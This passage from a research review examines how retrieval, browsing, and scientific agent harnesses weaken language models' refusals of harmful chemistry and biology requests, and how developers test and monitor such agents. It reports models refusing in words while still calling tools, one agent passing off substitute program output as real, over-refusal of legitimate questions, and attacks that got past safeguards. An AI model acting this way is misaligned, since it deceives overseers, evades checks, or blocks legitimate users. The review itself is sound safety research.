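A separate group later tested whether a retrieved page has to contain the answer to make a model less safe. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gave five open-weight models 346 harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The models also received a document with the answer, documents on the same topic without it, unrelated documents, or no documents. Every model gave harmful responses most often when it had a document with the answer. With documents on the topic that lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as with no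 documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen showed the clearest increase in harmful responses.

Four of the eight models in AgentReveal were Qwen models. Warning pages raised their scores by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the other four, so the tendency for warnings to backfire may be partly a trait of Qwen models.

The size of the effect should also be treated with caution because two ways of calculating it give different results. Nawal and colleagues give a confidence interval for each model's change in score, and for all four Qwen models the interval lies below the change calculated from the averages. The midpoints of the eight intervals suggest a rise of about 0.26 for warning pages instead of 0.45, and about 0.64 instead of 0.86 for fetched pages in general. The two calculations may cover slightly different sets of requests. By either calculation, fetching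 pages reliably raised the score of all eight models, but warning pages did so for only five.

The automated grading seems reasonable for measuring refusal. GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other, and a second model agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time on whether a response scored at least 3. But the annotators were graduate students in language technology, who could judge whether a response complied and probably not whether its chemistry was right. The average score of 2.51 with a fetched page, on the 42 requests about chemical and biological harm, therefore measures harmful compliance and not uplift.

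Models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* were safest when given unrelated documents, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser warn against overestimating the models' safety from this result. A response that the answer isn't in the documents doesn't show that the model would refuse to provide it, and a better search could lead to a harmful response instead.

The choice of pages also limits what AgentReveal can show about ordinary use. The pages came from a search program that looked specifically for ones likely to enable each act and found opposing pages incidentally. Pages with different stances also differ in length, source and vocabulary, any of which could affect the model. A real agent might find less relevant pages or never search. When Nawal and colleagues let 11 models decide whether to fetch anything, the share of harmful requests that led to a fetch ranged from 1% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 85% for the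 smallest Qwen model.

### Larger commercial models

Nawal and colleagues repeated two of their comparisons on six larger models. The table shows how much the score changed when the agent fetched a warning page, and how much it changed when the agent fetched the page during the request instead of beforehand.

| Model | Warning page, all subjects except copyright | Warning page, chemical and biological | Fetching during the request |
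|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.41 | +0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.48 | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 for warnings, 3.7 for timing) | +0.07 | 0.00 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | +0.31 | −0.37 |

The changes were mostly in the same direction as before, but they were tiny for half of the models. Claude had refused everything when it had no page, and warning pages did not change its responses to chemical and biological requests. The first column leaves out copyright because the warning pages for those requests discussed copyright enforcement rather than the requested work. Those pages made four of the models much less compliant.

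None of the six is a current flagship. Refusals generally fall less in larger models, which is some reason for optimism. Yu and colleagues tested Gemma models of four sizes and emphasise that the gap between model and agent persisted in the largest, though it was also much smaller there. On the plainly unsafe prompts, Wikipedia access lowered refusals by 31 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 6 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. On a harder set of harmful tasks, the drop was 58 points in the smallest model and 21 in the largest.

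Commercial agents can still be less cautious than a plain model. Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's Operator, an early browsing agent, refused 79% of the unsafe prompts, while a model without tools refused 97%. Operator also had many other abilities and its own instructions, so retrieval may account for only part of the difference. Lee and colleagues' mixed results with scientific harnesses also suggest that the details of the harness matter.

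A related test on recent flagship models suggests that they are less likely to refuse when a hazard is described on a page than when the user describes it. *SEAM* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the only sign of harm appeared on the screen. General-purpose models carried out the harmful action in 18% to 52% of tasks, depending on the model, when they reasoned before acting, and in 71% to 92% when they did not. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, the range across all these models fell to between 1% and 22%. The models evidently had enough knowledge to refuse but often failed to apply it to what was on the screen. The tasks were not about chemistry, but a chemistry agent could similarly read that a substance was dangerous and carry on.

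### Remedies and their cost to usefulness

Adding safety instructions is the easiest remedy, but it does not always help. On one set of harmful tasks, Yu and colleagues found that such instructions raised a Llama web agent's refusal rate from 62% to 79%, close to the 82% of the model alone. The same instructions had no effect on Qwen's refusal rate on those tasks.

Changing the retrieved pages only partly helps. In AgentReveal, replacing pages with 400-word summaries removed about a third of the rise in score. Giving the model only the most relevant passages removed almost none of it, because those passages are the closest to the harmful subject. A filter that checked pages for unsafe content flagged 39% of the directly enabling pages and 19% of the opposing ones. Stricter filtering would presumably remove more of the safety information that legitimate users need.

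Filtering the agent's responses worked much better, cutting the share that scored 3 or higher from 46% to 5%. Nawal and colleagues stress that this was still above the 4% for filtered responses without retrieval, but the difference of 1.5 percentage points is small compared with the improvement. A more serious problem is that the filter also rejected 21% to 25% of acceptable responses. These were all responses to harmful requests, so the test does not show how often the filter would block responses to ordinary chemists.

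Fetching the page before the model sees the request lowers compliance and may also make the agent more useful. On 94 trivia questions, it raised the average accuracy of seven models from 69% to 85%, perhaps because they no longer had to operate the tool and answer at the same time. The method suits an assistant that works from a document the user has supplied, but it is hard to apply to a search agent, which must know the question before deciding what to look up.

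Training produced the largest improvement. Zhan and colleagues rewarded their agents for correct answers to factual questions, safe and helpful responses to harmful requests, and safe search queries, and penalised unsafe queries. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful answers on the set of 313 requests fell from 36% to 0.2%, compared with 14% for the original model without search. Accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 55%. In the 3-billion-parameter model, harmful answers fell by a smaller proportion, from 64% to 15%.

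The trained agent achieved this partly by searching less often, on 5% of the harmful requests instead of 69%. Searching less is sensible when a request is openly harmful, but could be a drawback when it uses an obscure chemical name, because a search might reveal the danger. Results on trivia questions are also weak evidence of whether the agent would still help a toxicologist. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request because the retrieved documents contain harmful text. It proposes adjusting the model's internal processing to reduce such refusals. A remedy for chemistry agents would need to be tested for both kinds of error.

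Another remedy is to stop the tool call. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) let seven small open-weight models choose whether to fetch a page when given a harmful request. When the models fetched one, an average of 74.5% of their responses were harmful. Preventing the call would not have prevented all the harm, because some models also answered from memory. One Mistral model fetched a page for only 8% of the requests but gave harmful responses to 67%.

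Safety warnings in the instructions or the tool's description reduced fetching by an average of 14 percentage points, but even with both, some models still fetched pages for most harmful requests. Training models to refuse in writing also reduced fetching in some cases. Yet in 34% of the harmful calls, the model refused in writing but used the tool anyway. Fetching a web page may do little damage if the user receives only the refusal, but a call to a laboratory instrument can start the experiment, and a safeguard that checks only the written response would miss the call.

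## Five scientific agents tested on harmful chemistry requests

The retrieval experiments varied only the pages an agent read, and few of their requests concerned chemistry. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues instead tested whole scientific agents that other groups had built, using only requests about harmful chemistry.

The researchers used five harnesses. CACTUS and ChemToolAgent connect a model to chemistry software, Biomni and STELLA are for biomedical research, and DrugAgent has several language-model agents cooperate on writing programs for drug discovery. The researchers ran four OpenAI models in each harness: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna. They also sent the same requests to each model without a harness, so any difference between a model's results with and without one comes from the harness or from chance.

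The 50 requests came from a benchmark that *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced to test models on hazardous science. They are questions about how to change a compound to make it more harmful, for example more toxic or corrosive. The harmful purpose is plain from the wording, so a model doesn't need a search to recognize it.

### The difference measure

Each system received each request three times. Lee and colleagues counted a request as a case of harmful compliance if at least one of the three responses was harmful. They then compared the two rates:

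effect of the harness = harmful compliance with the harness − harmful compliance without it

On its own, GPT-5.2 complied with one of the 50 requests (2%). Inside ChemToolAgent, it complied with ten (20%), an increase of 18 percentage points.

Without the subtraction, a harness could look dangerous only because the model inside it was already compliant. But if a model complies with nearly every harmful request on its own, a harness can't raise compliance much, so a small difference wouldn't show that the agent is safe.

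The any-of-three rule gives higher figures than the share of responses that were harmful. With GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, half of all responses were harmful, but 72% of requests got at least one harmful response. The rule can also give different figures for the same number of harmful responses. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave two harmful responses in 150, both to the same request, so its figure was 2%. Inside CACTUS it also gave two, but to different requests, so its figure was 4%.

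### Results for plainly worded requests

| Requests with at least one harmful response in three | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Each request counts for two percentage points, so many of these differences are too small to interpret. The coin-toss reasoning used for Coscientist's refusals gives a rough guide. If ChemToolAgent had no effect on GPT-5.2, a split as uneven as ten requests to one would occur less than 2% of the time. The split for Biomni with GPT-5.5 was seven to two, and one at least that uneven would occur at least 6% of the time by chance, so the evidence for an effect is weak. By this standard, only four of the 20 combinations show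 a clear rise: GPT-5.2 in ChemToolAgent, Biomni and DrugAgent, and GPT-5.5 in DrugAgent. DrugAgent probably also had a real effect on GPT-5.6-Luna.

STELLA is an important exception because it is a full scientific agent and did not raise the rate for any model.

No harness raised the rate for GPT-6-Luna, and DrugAgent's effect shrinks across the table from 70 points to 46, 18 and 0. That is encouraging, but it's not clear why the newest model gave so few harmful responses. Without a harness, a keyword detector found explicit refusals in only 46% of GPT-6-Luna's responses, compared with 99% of GPT-5.2's. In DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna's figure fell to 9%, yet almost none of its responses were harmful. It may have been steering users towards something safer or giving incomplete or useless answers. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell from their totals what those responses contained. Under persistent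 adversarial questioning, though, the harnesses raised GPT-6-Luna's rate from 2% to between 8% and 30%, and GPT-5.5's from 2% to between 38% and 60%.

### Willingness and accuracy moved separately

Changes in the agents' scientific accuracy did not consistently predict changes in their harmful compliance. With GPT-5.2, ChemToolAgent raised accuracy on the 50 graduate-level science questions slightly, from 62% to 68%, and Biomni raised it to 70%, but harmful compliance also rose with both. STELLA raised accuracy the most, to 76%, and left harmful compliance at 2%. DrugAgent cut accuracy to 28%, about what guessing among four options would score, and produced by far the most harmful compliance.

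DrugAgent's 72% is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of danger. Its low accuracy may partly be because it was designed to write programs, not to answer exam questions. But if its chemistry was as poor on the harmful requests, many of its answers would have been wrong. It would then have failed seriously at refusing, but perhaps given only modest help. The ChemToolAgent and Biomni results may be more worrying because those agents lost no accuracy, although their compliance increased less.

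CACTUS was the reverse case, in which refusals weakened but little harm followed. With GPT-5.2, 82% of CACTUS's responses and 84% of ChemToolAgent's were refusals. About 15% of ChemToolAgent's responses were harmful, nearly all of those that were not refusals, compared with about 1% of CACTUS's.

A separate benchmark suggests that CACTUS's good safety record partly reflects its limited abilities. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested CACTUS and ChemToolAgent on 24 hazardous tasks and 24 matched harmless ones, counting only complete procedures. CACTUS produced none for the hazardous tasks and one for the harmless tasks, while ChemToolAgent produced three and eleven. CACTUS answers short queries about molecules and rarely writes a full procedure, even when the task is harmless.

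### Who judged the answers

Three automated judges assessed whether each response was harmful. Two answered yes or no, and the third gave a score out of five. All three ran on GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models under test, so they may share the same mistakes. No chemist checked whether the answers were correct. ChemCrow's developers had already found that a language-model grader preferred fluent answers with bad chemistry.

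Newer judges seem to have a similar weakness. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) changed critical values in answers to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures would no longer work. Judges running on Gemini 3.1 Pro that gave a single overall mark for harm hardly changed their scores. Lee and colleagues' comparison can still be useful, because the same judges graded the bare models and the agents, so a general tendency to overrate harm would affect both. It would distort the difference only if a harness also changed the style of the answers, for example by making them longer or more technical, which is quite likely.

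### What the 50 requests can represent

The requests are for a modification or a reaction, so even a perfect answer would be far from a procedure someone could follow in a laboratory. Zhu and colleagues built over 90% of their benchmark by inserting database facts, such as a compound's name, into prepared sentences. Li and colleagues rated the severity of questions in several benchmarks and found that those in *SafeSci* tend to be at the lower levels.

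The requests may also be unusually easy for GPT-5.2 to refuse. Zhu and colleagues reported that the bare model responded safely to only 16% of their hazardous chemistry requests, but Lee and colleagues saw it refuse 99% of the time on 50 requests selected from the same benchmark. The selection could explain most of this gap. The 50 seem to come from the requests to make a compound more toxic, which account for 3,000 of the 14,625 hazardous chemistry requests. If GPT-5.2 refused nearly all of those and hardly any of the others, it would score about 20% on the whole set. Differences in scoring may also have contributed.

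If that is right, the five-harness study measured how well refusals hold up on the types of request where they were strongest. GPT-5.2 may comply with other hazardous chemistry requests even without a harness, in which case the problem lies in the model itself.

All four models also came from one company. Claude, Gemini or the open-weight models that many academic groups use could respond differently to the same harnesses.

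### Tools, instructions or repetition

Lee and colleagues compared whole agents, so the table cannot show whether the tools, the instructions, the extra text or the repeated calls to the model weakened the refusals. The retrieval studies suggest some possible causes, such as instructions to act before answering.

The researchers switched off the tools or the memory in STELLA and Biomni, but only in the adversarial tests and only with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Harmful compliance changed by at most six points, sometimes upwards, and stayed at least 20 points higher than in the bare models. Taken at face value, this suggests that most of the increase over the bare models did not come from the tools, so removing an agent's most dangerous tool might not make it safe.

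However, the evidence is thin, and Lee and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. STELLA kept its code interpreter because it needs one to write its final answer, and removing a component can disrupt the rest of the system. A better-controlled experiment would send plainly worded requests to GPT-5.2 in ChemToolAgent, with the same instructions and number of steps but with tools that return nothing useful.

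### Scoring the harm as well as the refusal

*SciHazard* fills some of these gaps. It has 2,400 hazardous questions and 600 that use similar vocabulary for legitimate purposes such as detection or emergency response. The questions cover 12 subjects, from chemistry to law and economics. Each response gets a score:

harm score = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. E is how complete and workable the answer is, from 1 to 4. N is how much the answer adds to what is easy to find, also from 1 to 4. The system estimates N by searching the web for the answer's main claims and judging how hard it would be to combine them.

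If a model gives a fairly workable answer (E = 3) to a question of severity 4, and the answer repeats a public page (N = 1), the score is 4 × 1 × (3 + 1) / 8 = 2. If the same answer drew together sources that are hard to find and combine (N = 4), the score would be 3.5.

Including N makes the score a better measure of uplift than a plain count of harmful answers. But because the formula adds E and N, a complete answer that contributes nothing new still gets five-eighths of the maximum score. A measure of uplift alone should score that answer close to zero.

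Li and colleagues checked their method's automated scores against human experts' marks, which is its main advantage over the judges in the five-harness study. Three doctoral candidates marked responses to 173 questions, spending about an hour and a half on each. They agreed with each other only moderately when they gave one overall mark for harm (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much better when they marked workability (0.81) and novelty (0.77) separately. For the judge used in the main tests, agreement between the automated scores and the experts' was 0.75, compared with 0.44 for the best existing method.

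According to Li and colleagues, "deep research" agents, which search the web at length and write a report, scored 32.3% higher on average than standard models, but the two groups contained different mixtures of models. Two open-source research harnesses, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each ran with the same three models, which allows a comparison similar to Lee and colleagues'.

| Average harm score | Model alone | In DeerFlow | In WebThinker |
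|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.52 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 1.56 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.12 |

The average rise across the six pairs is nearly half, so the headline figure probably understates the effect. The one fall was for Qwen in DeerFlow, but that pair also refused 88% of the legitimate questions, compared with 17% for Qwen alone.

Scores rose because one product refused less often and the other gave more harmful answers. OpenAI's o3 refused 82% of hazardous questions, while o3 Deep Research refused 45% and gave slightly less harmful answers when it did respond. Google's product refused a little more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% against 58%, but its answers scored 29% higher for harm. The drop in refusals from o3 to o3 Deep Research is the effect that Lee and colleagues measured. A test that only counted refusals would barely detect the problem with Google's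 product. These figures are averages over all 12 subjects, so they support the chemistry results but don't replace them.

### What other science benchmarks measure

Yao and colleagues used a much stricter standard for counting a failure than the test with the 50 requests. In their main test, which included deliberate attacks, four models running as chemistry and materials agents released complete hazardous procedures in 25.6% of runs. The procedures were complete in form, but nobody checked whether they would work. The team didn't test any models without the agent harness, so it is unclear how much the harness contributed to the failures.

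Older benchmarks mostly test models without an agent harness. *SoSBench* (2025) based its requests on regulations in six scientific fields and reported harmful responses from DeepSeek-R1 in 84.9% of cases and from GPT-4.1 in 50.3%. Rates that high leave little room for a harness to raise them. Zhu and colleagues also measured how often models refuse legitimate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 93% of those in biology but only 8% of those in chemistry, so a model's caution in one science poorly predicts its caution in another.

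*SafeScientist* (2025) includes 240 research tasks. Some are openly malicious, and in others the harm is concealed, accidental or part of the procedure. *SciTrace* (2026) describes another 120 tasks from the same benchmark that involve scientific tools, with a separate score for the safety of the tool calls. Li and colleagues object that 76% of the *SafeScientist* questions describe catastrophes that are infeasible in practice.

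Accidents need a separate test, because a model could refuse every request about weapons and still be bad at identifying hazards and predicting what will go wrong. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tests these skills with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios.

### The case for testing the assembled agent

Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should test an agent in the form people will use, and repeat the test whenever the model, instructions, tools or order of steps changes. Their strongest evidence is that GPT-5.2's rate of 2% poorly predicted the rates of 2%, 20% and 72% that followed.

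Studies of general-purpose agents have found similar effects. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often under one harness as under another. The safest model also depended on the harness, so choosing a model by its safety ranking in another system could mean choosing a less safe one.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the largest body of contrary evidence, with a preregistered main analysis and 60,112 scored results. It tested six models alone and in three harnesses. Two harnesses lowered average safety scores by less than one percentage point. The third lowered them by 7.3 points, largely because it removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing the questions on. Differences between benchmarks explained about 33 times as much of the variation in scores as differences between harnesses.

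These results conflict less than they first seem to, partly because Gringras tested bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and none of his benchmarks included requests for dangerous chemistry. His averages also hid large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions and in the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. He therefore also recommends testing each configuration, and he rejects any general claim that harnesses make models less safe. He warns that identifying refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. Lee and colleagues used a keyword detector to measure refusals, so their refusal rates deserve less trust than their harmful-compliance rates.

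A harness can also make a model safer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 that never refused harmful tasks until the developers added a separate safety check and made refusal one of the available actions. The agents then refused over 90% of harmful tasks and still completed 93% and 99% of harmless ones. An agent whose only options are tool calls and a final answer may have no convenient way to refuse.

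Tests of the assembled agent should also score its actions, which Lee and colleagues did not do. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. Between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. Requests in the tool version named particular tools, so the wording may explain some of this. Safety reminders in the instructions reduced the problem in all five models but did not eliminate it.

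Lee and colleagues needed 3,600 responses to test 24 systems on the plainly worded requests alone. The developer of a single agent needs to test only that agent and its bare model, which takes 300 responses by the same method. Automated grading makes that practical. Experts would need about 450 hours to grade them if they spent an hour and a half on each answer, as Li and colleagues' annotators did.

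## How developers assess products that can browse and act

Developers of the largest models test them before release and use the results to choose safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this process in unusual detail for a product with tools. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined two earlier products, deep research for long web searches and Operator for clicking and typing on websites. It could also run code and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive.

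OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first OpenAI product classified as High for biological risk.

### What "High" means

OpenAI assigns its models risk levels under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) lists the thresholds. A model reaches High if it can help novices create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or if it can fully automate the production cycle. A High model needs strong safeguards against misuse before release, and development of a Critical model must halt until better safeguards exist. OpenAI rated deep research Medium, one level below High, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce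 a known biological threat.

These levels describe what a model can do, not how readily the public version does it. OpenAI therefore ran many of the tests on a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent, which lacked the usual training to refuse.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a High rating, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A few months earlier, it had judged that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach High. ChatGPT agent was only a small improvement on models that were already close to the threshold, but the company reasoned that a series of small improvements can cross a threshold even if none of them looks decisive. This policy seems sensible, but it makes the label less informative, because a High rating can now mean either that tests demonstrated the ability or that the company could no longer rule it out.

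The rating is even less informative about chemistry. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because biological threats could do more harm, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. All seven kinds of test in the ChatGPT agent card concern biology. Skills such as reading papers and fixing failed experiments probably carry over to chemistry, but a model could still be much better at one science than the other.

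### When an agent can look up the answers

Most of these tests are meant to measure whether a model can solve a problem. A model with a browser may find the solution online instead, which raises its score without showing that it can solve the problem itself. OpenAI calls this contamination. Developers used to guard against it by keeping test questions out of the training data, but that doesn't help if the agent can open a page with the answers during the test.

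Contamination isn't always easy to recognise. In the deep research card, OpenAI gives the example of hacking exercises in which a model has to find a secret piece of text. Sometimes the model read the text in a published solution. In other cases it might find a partial solution or a solution to a different exercise, neither of which should count as contamination.

Because models could find test answers online, OpenAI blocked websites that contained them, built classifiers to estimate how much contamination remained, and wrote new tests that it never published. Blocking can miss a page, and correcting for contamination can change the conclusion. On a test of finding and fixing errors in published biology protocols, OpenAI first reported that o3 with browsing scored 43%, just above the median human expert's 42%. After further work to remove contamination, OpenAI reported a lower score that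 put o3 below the median expert.

A developer can sometimes reach a conclusion without settling every doubtful case. Suppose an agent answers 55 of 100 questions correctly, 8 of them after opening a page that contained the answer. Without those pages, it would have got between 47 and 55 right. If the danger threshold is 60, the agent falls below it either way. OpenAI used this reasoning for deep research's hacking ability, which stayed below High even when the company counted the contaminated attempts as successes.

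Browsing can also lower a score when the grading is flawed. When testers asked deep research about a well-known person's children, it could correctly list more children than the outdated answer key did. ChatGPT agent scored below o3 on a set of simple factual questions, partly because its more thorough research exposed possible flaws in the grading.

Switching the browser off avoids these problems, but then the test no longer covers the product people will use. It also excludes real help that browsing can give, since an agent may well find an obscure paper that supplies a missing step in a harmful project. Someone attempting such a project will not find an answer key for it online, so a useful test would block answer keys but leave research papers available.

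### What the tests of ChatGPT agent found

OpenAI's main question sets compared the agent with earlier models and human experts.

| Biology test | ChatGPT agent's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments, 350 questions | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols, 108 questions | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
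| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Some benefit from browsing | Above 63%, the 80th percentile of experts, but not above their consensus score of 80% |

The last row is the best evidence that the browser helped. OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific had never published these questions, so the agent could not have found the answer key. They wrote the questions to be obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience. The improvement suggests that a persistent searcher can find some of what experts regard as tacit knowledge online.

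SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the agent independently. The agent did better than o3 on tasks that benefited from combining several sources, and about as well on tasks that benefited little. On ten very hard biology questions that depended mainly on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. The difference is probably real, because a system no better than o3 would get four or more right at most about one time in 20, although SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. Two virologists who worked with the agent found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models and could complete several connected parts of a project in one conversation.

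Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its answers at about the level of a specialist, but it did worse on tasks that required it to act, possibly because of incomplete responses and technical faults. They expected it to be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Its remaining mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. These opinions fall well short of showing that the agent met the definition of High, which concerns novices. In OpenAI's trial, the agent had no large effect on novices' scores.

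When testers assess a live product, a low score may reflect a fault that the developer soon fixes. Partway through SecureBio's testing, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single short step, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. In another task, it could not install a biological design program, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the original program's. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what the model can do with better instructions, longer runs or a different harness.

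### Safeguards around the browser

Several of the safeguards OpenAI added for browsing protect the user. The agent asks for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email, and it pauses if the user stops watching while it is logged in to a sensitive account. OpenAI also trained it to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages, an attack known as prompt injection. These measures do little to stop a user who intends harm and would confirm the purchase when asked.

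Other measures limit what a malicious user can do. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse transactions for regulated goods and blocked it from certain websites associated with illegal activity. The agent's code could fetch only images and certain datasets from the internet. In chemistry, the limit on transactions matters most because obtaining materials is one of the main obstacles to a harmful project. But the limit wouldn't cover ordinary, unregulated chemicals, and a user could still place an order without the agent.

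The most important safeguard scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer as the agent works. A fast classifier first checks whether the text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides whether it falls into a dangerous category and whether the user may see it. Scanning the tool calls could catch an agent that refuses in words but acts anyway, as some did in the retrieval experiments.

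OpenAI published enough figures for a rough estimate of how well the layers work together. On difficult prompts from biologists who were trying to defeat its training, the model alone gave an unsafe response 12.1% of the time. The classifier caught 96.0% of text about biology, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous text in its own test. If these failures were independent,

unsafe responses that reach the user = 0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

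The monitor would cut the rate from about 12% to 2.4%. The true figure could be higher, because a request that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. It could also be lower, because OpenAI tested the reasoning model on especially hard examples, including some that an earlier version had misclassified. About a third of what the reasoning model flagged in that test was acceptable, so the protection also hinders legitimate users.

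OpenAI describes both stages as looking for biological threats. A question about a toxic chemical might count as biology, but one about making an explosive or an industrial gas probably would not. For those questions, the safeguards would be the model's refusal training and OpenAI's general enforcement of its usage policies. The company kept some details of its safeguards private, so it may have a separate monitor for chemistry. Still, the published account gives much better evidence of protection against biological misuse than against chemical misuse.

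Blocking the final answer may also be too late. OpenAI acknowledges that users could briefly see prohibited information in the agent's record of its work before the monitor blocked the answer, but considers such fragments unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. Coscientist's step-by-step documentation raised the same problem.

Outside testers found weaknesses before the release. The UK AI Security Institute identified seven attacks that worked across many harmful requests. OpenAI says it has fixed all seven. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing and warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use. FAR.AI still judged the agent more resistant to biological misuse than comparable models it had tested.

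OpenAI accepted that people might discover more such attacks. It expected a successful biological project to need weeks or months of persistent questions, which would give the company time to notice and ban the user. That estimate came from scenarios involving a respiratory virus. A simpler chemical project might need fewer questions and leave the company less time to react.

### Chemical and biological ratings in 2026

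Precautionary ratings soon became routine. OpenAI also treated the reasoning model in GPT-5, its next flagship, as High for biology and chemistry, according to the system card.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It gave the model the same protections, called ASL-3, as its predecessor.

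MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's decision on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, explains that Anthropic's tests concentrate on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The reason is that Anthropic already accepts that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy known weapons. This focus is a reasonable use of limited testing time, but it gives outsiders less new evidence about known chemical weapons, which are the more immediate concern with most attackers who lack a government's resources.

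Models may soon reach the higher threshold, CB-2. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model did not cross this threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believed that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thought that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain how far this was true.

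Biology seems to get more attention here too. In the most recent automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR could identify, introduced in May 2026, a model has to design sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. Success would be weak evidence about whether a model could invent a toxic chemical, which requires predicting how small molecules behave in the body and working out how to make them.

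Once a company assumes that a model can help with known weapons, the product's safety depends mainly on whether its safeguards still work when the model uses tools.

### Refusals when a model operates a computer

ChatGPT agent gave fewer unsafe responses than o3 on most of OpenAI's tests of prohibited requests. On conversations resembling real use, for example, 93.3% of its responses about violent crime were safe, compared with 83.8% of o3's. Tools therefore need not make a product less cautious if the developer trains it for the purpose. But OpenAI trained the two models separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools as the five-harness study did. The agent was also less cautious than Operator in some areas. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, while the o3 version of Operator refused 98%.

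Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report of February 2026 described new tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. Both models were found to be more susceptible to misuse. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported that the cases included assistance with developing chemical weapons. Anthropic described the models' contribution as small, so the headline suggests more help than Anthropic reported. The finding is still important because it comes from the developer itself and both models had been through extensive refusal training. It also fits the earlier evidence that models can overlook hazards on a screen.

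Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of an open-weight model with and without search. In chat, Beam refused or redirected to something safer 86.2% of harmful requests about chemical weapons. Across all subjects, it did this slightly less often when it had search, and hostile instructions from whoever had set up the model could have a larger effect.

Reflection AI also tested Beam as an agent in two ways. The first test gave the model a fixed record of an agent's work that stopped just before an unsafe action, and checked whether the model took that action. Beam never did. In the second test, another model played a malicious user who kept up the pressure over many turns, and Beam complied 14.5% of the time. The gap was larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.9% on the first test and 47.0% on the second. A developer that ran only the first test could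 have concluded that both models were almost perfectly safe.

Neither test included chemical weapons. Reflection AI left them out, along with biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and hacking, because realistic simulations were difficult to build and its tests of dangerous capabilities covered these subjects separately. For chemistry, the main capability test was a set of multiple-choice questions answered without tools.

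### A chemistry test without tools

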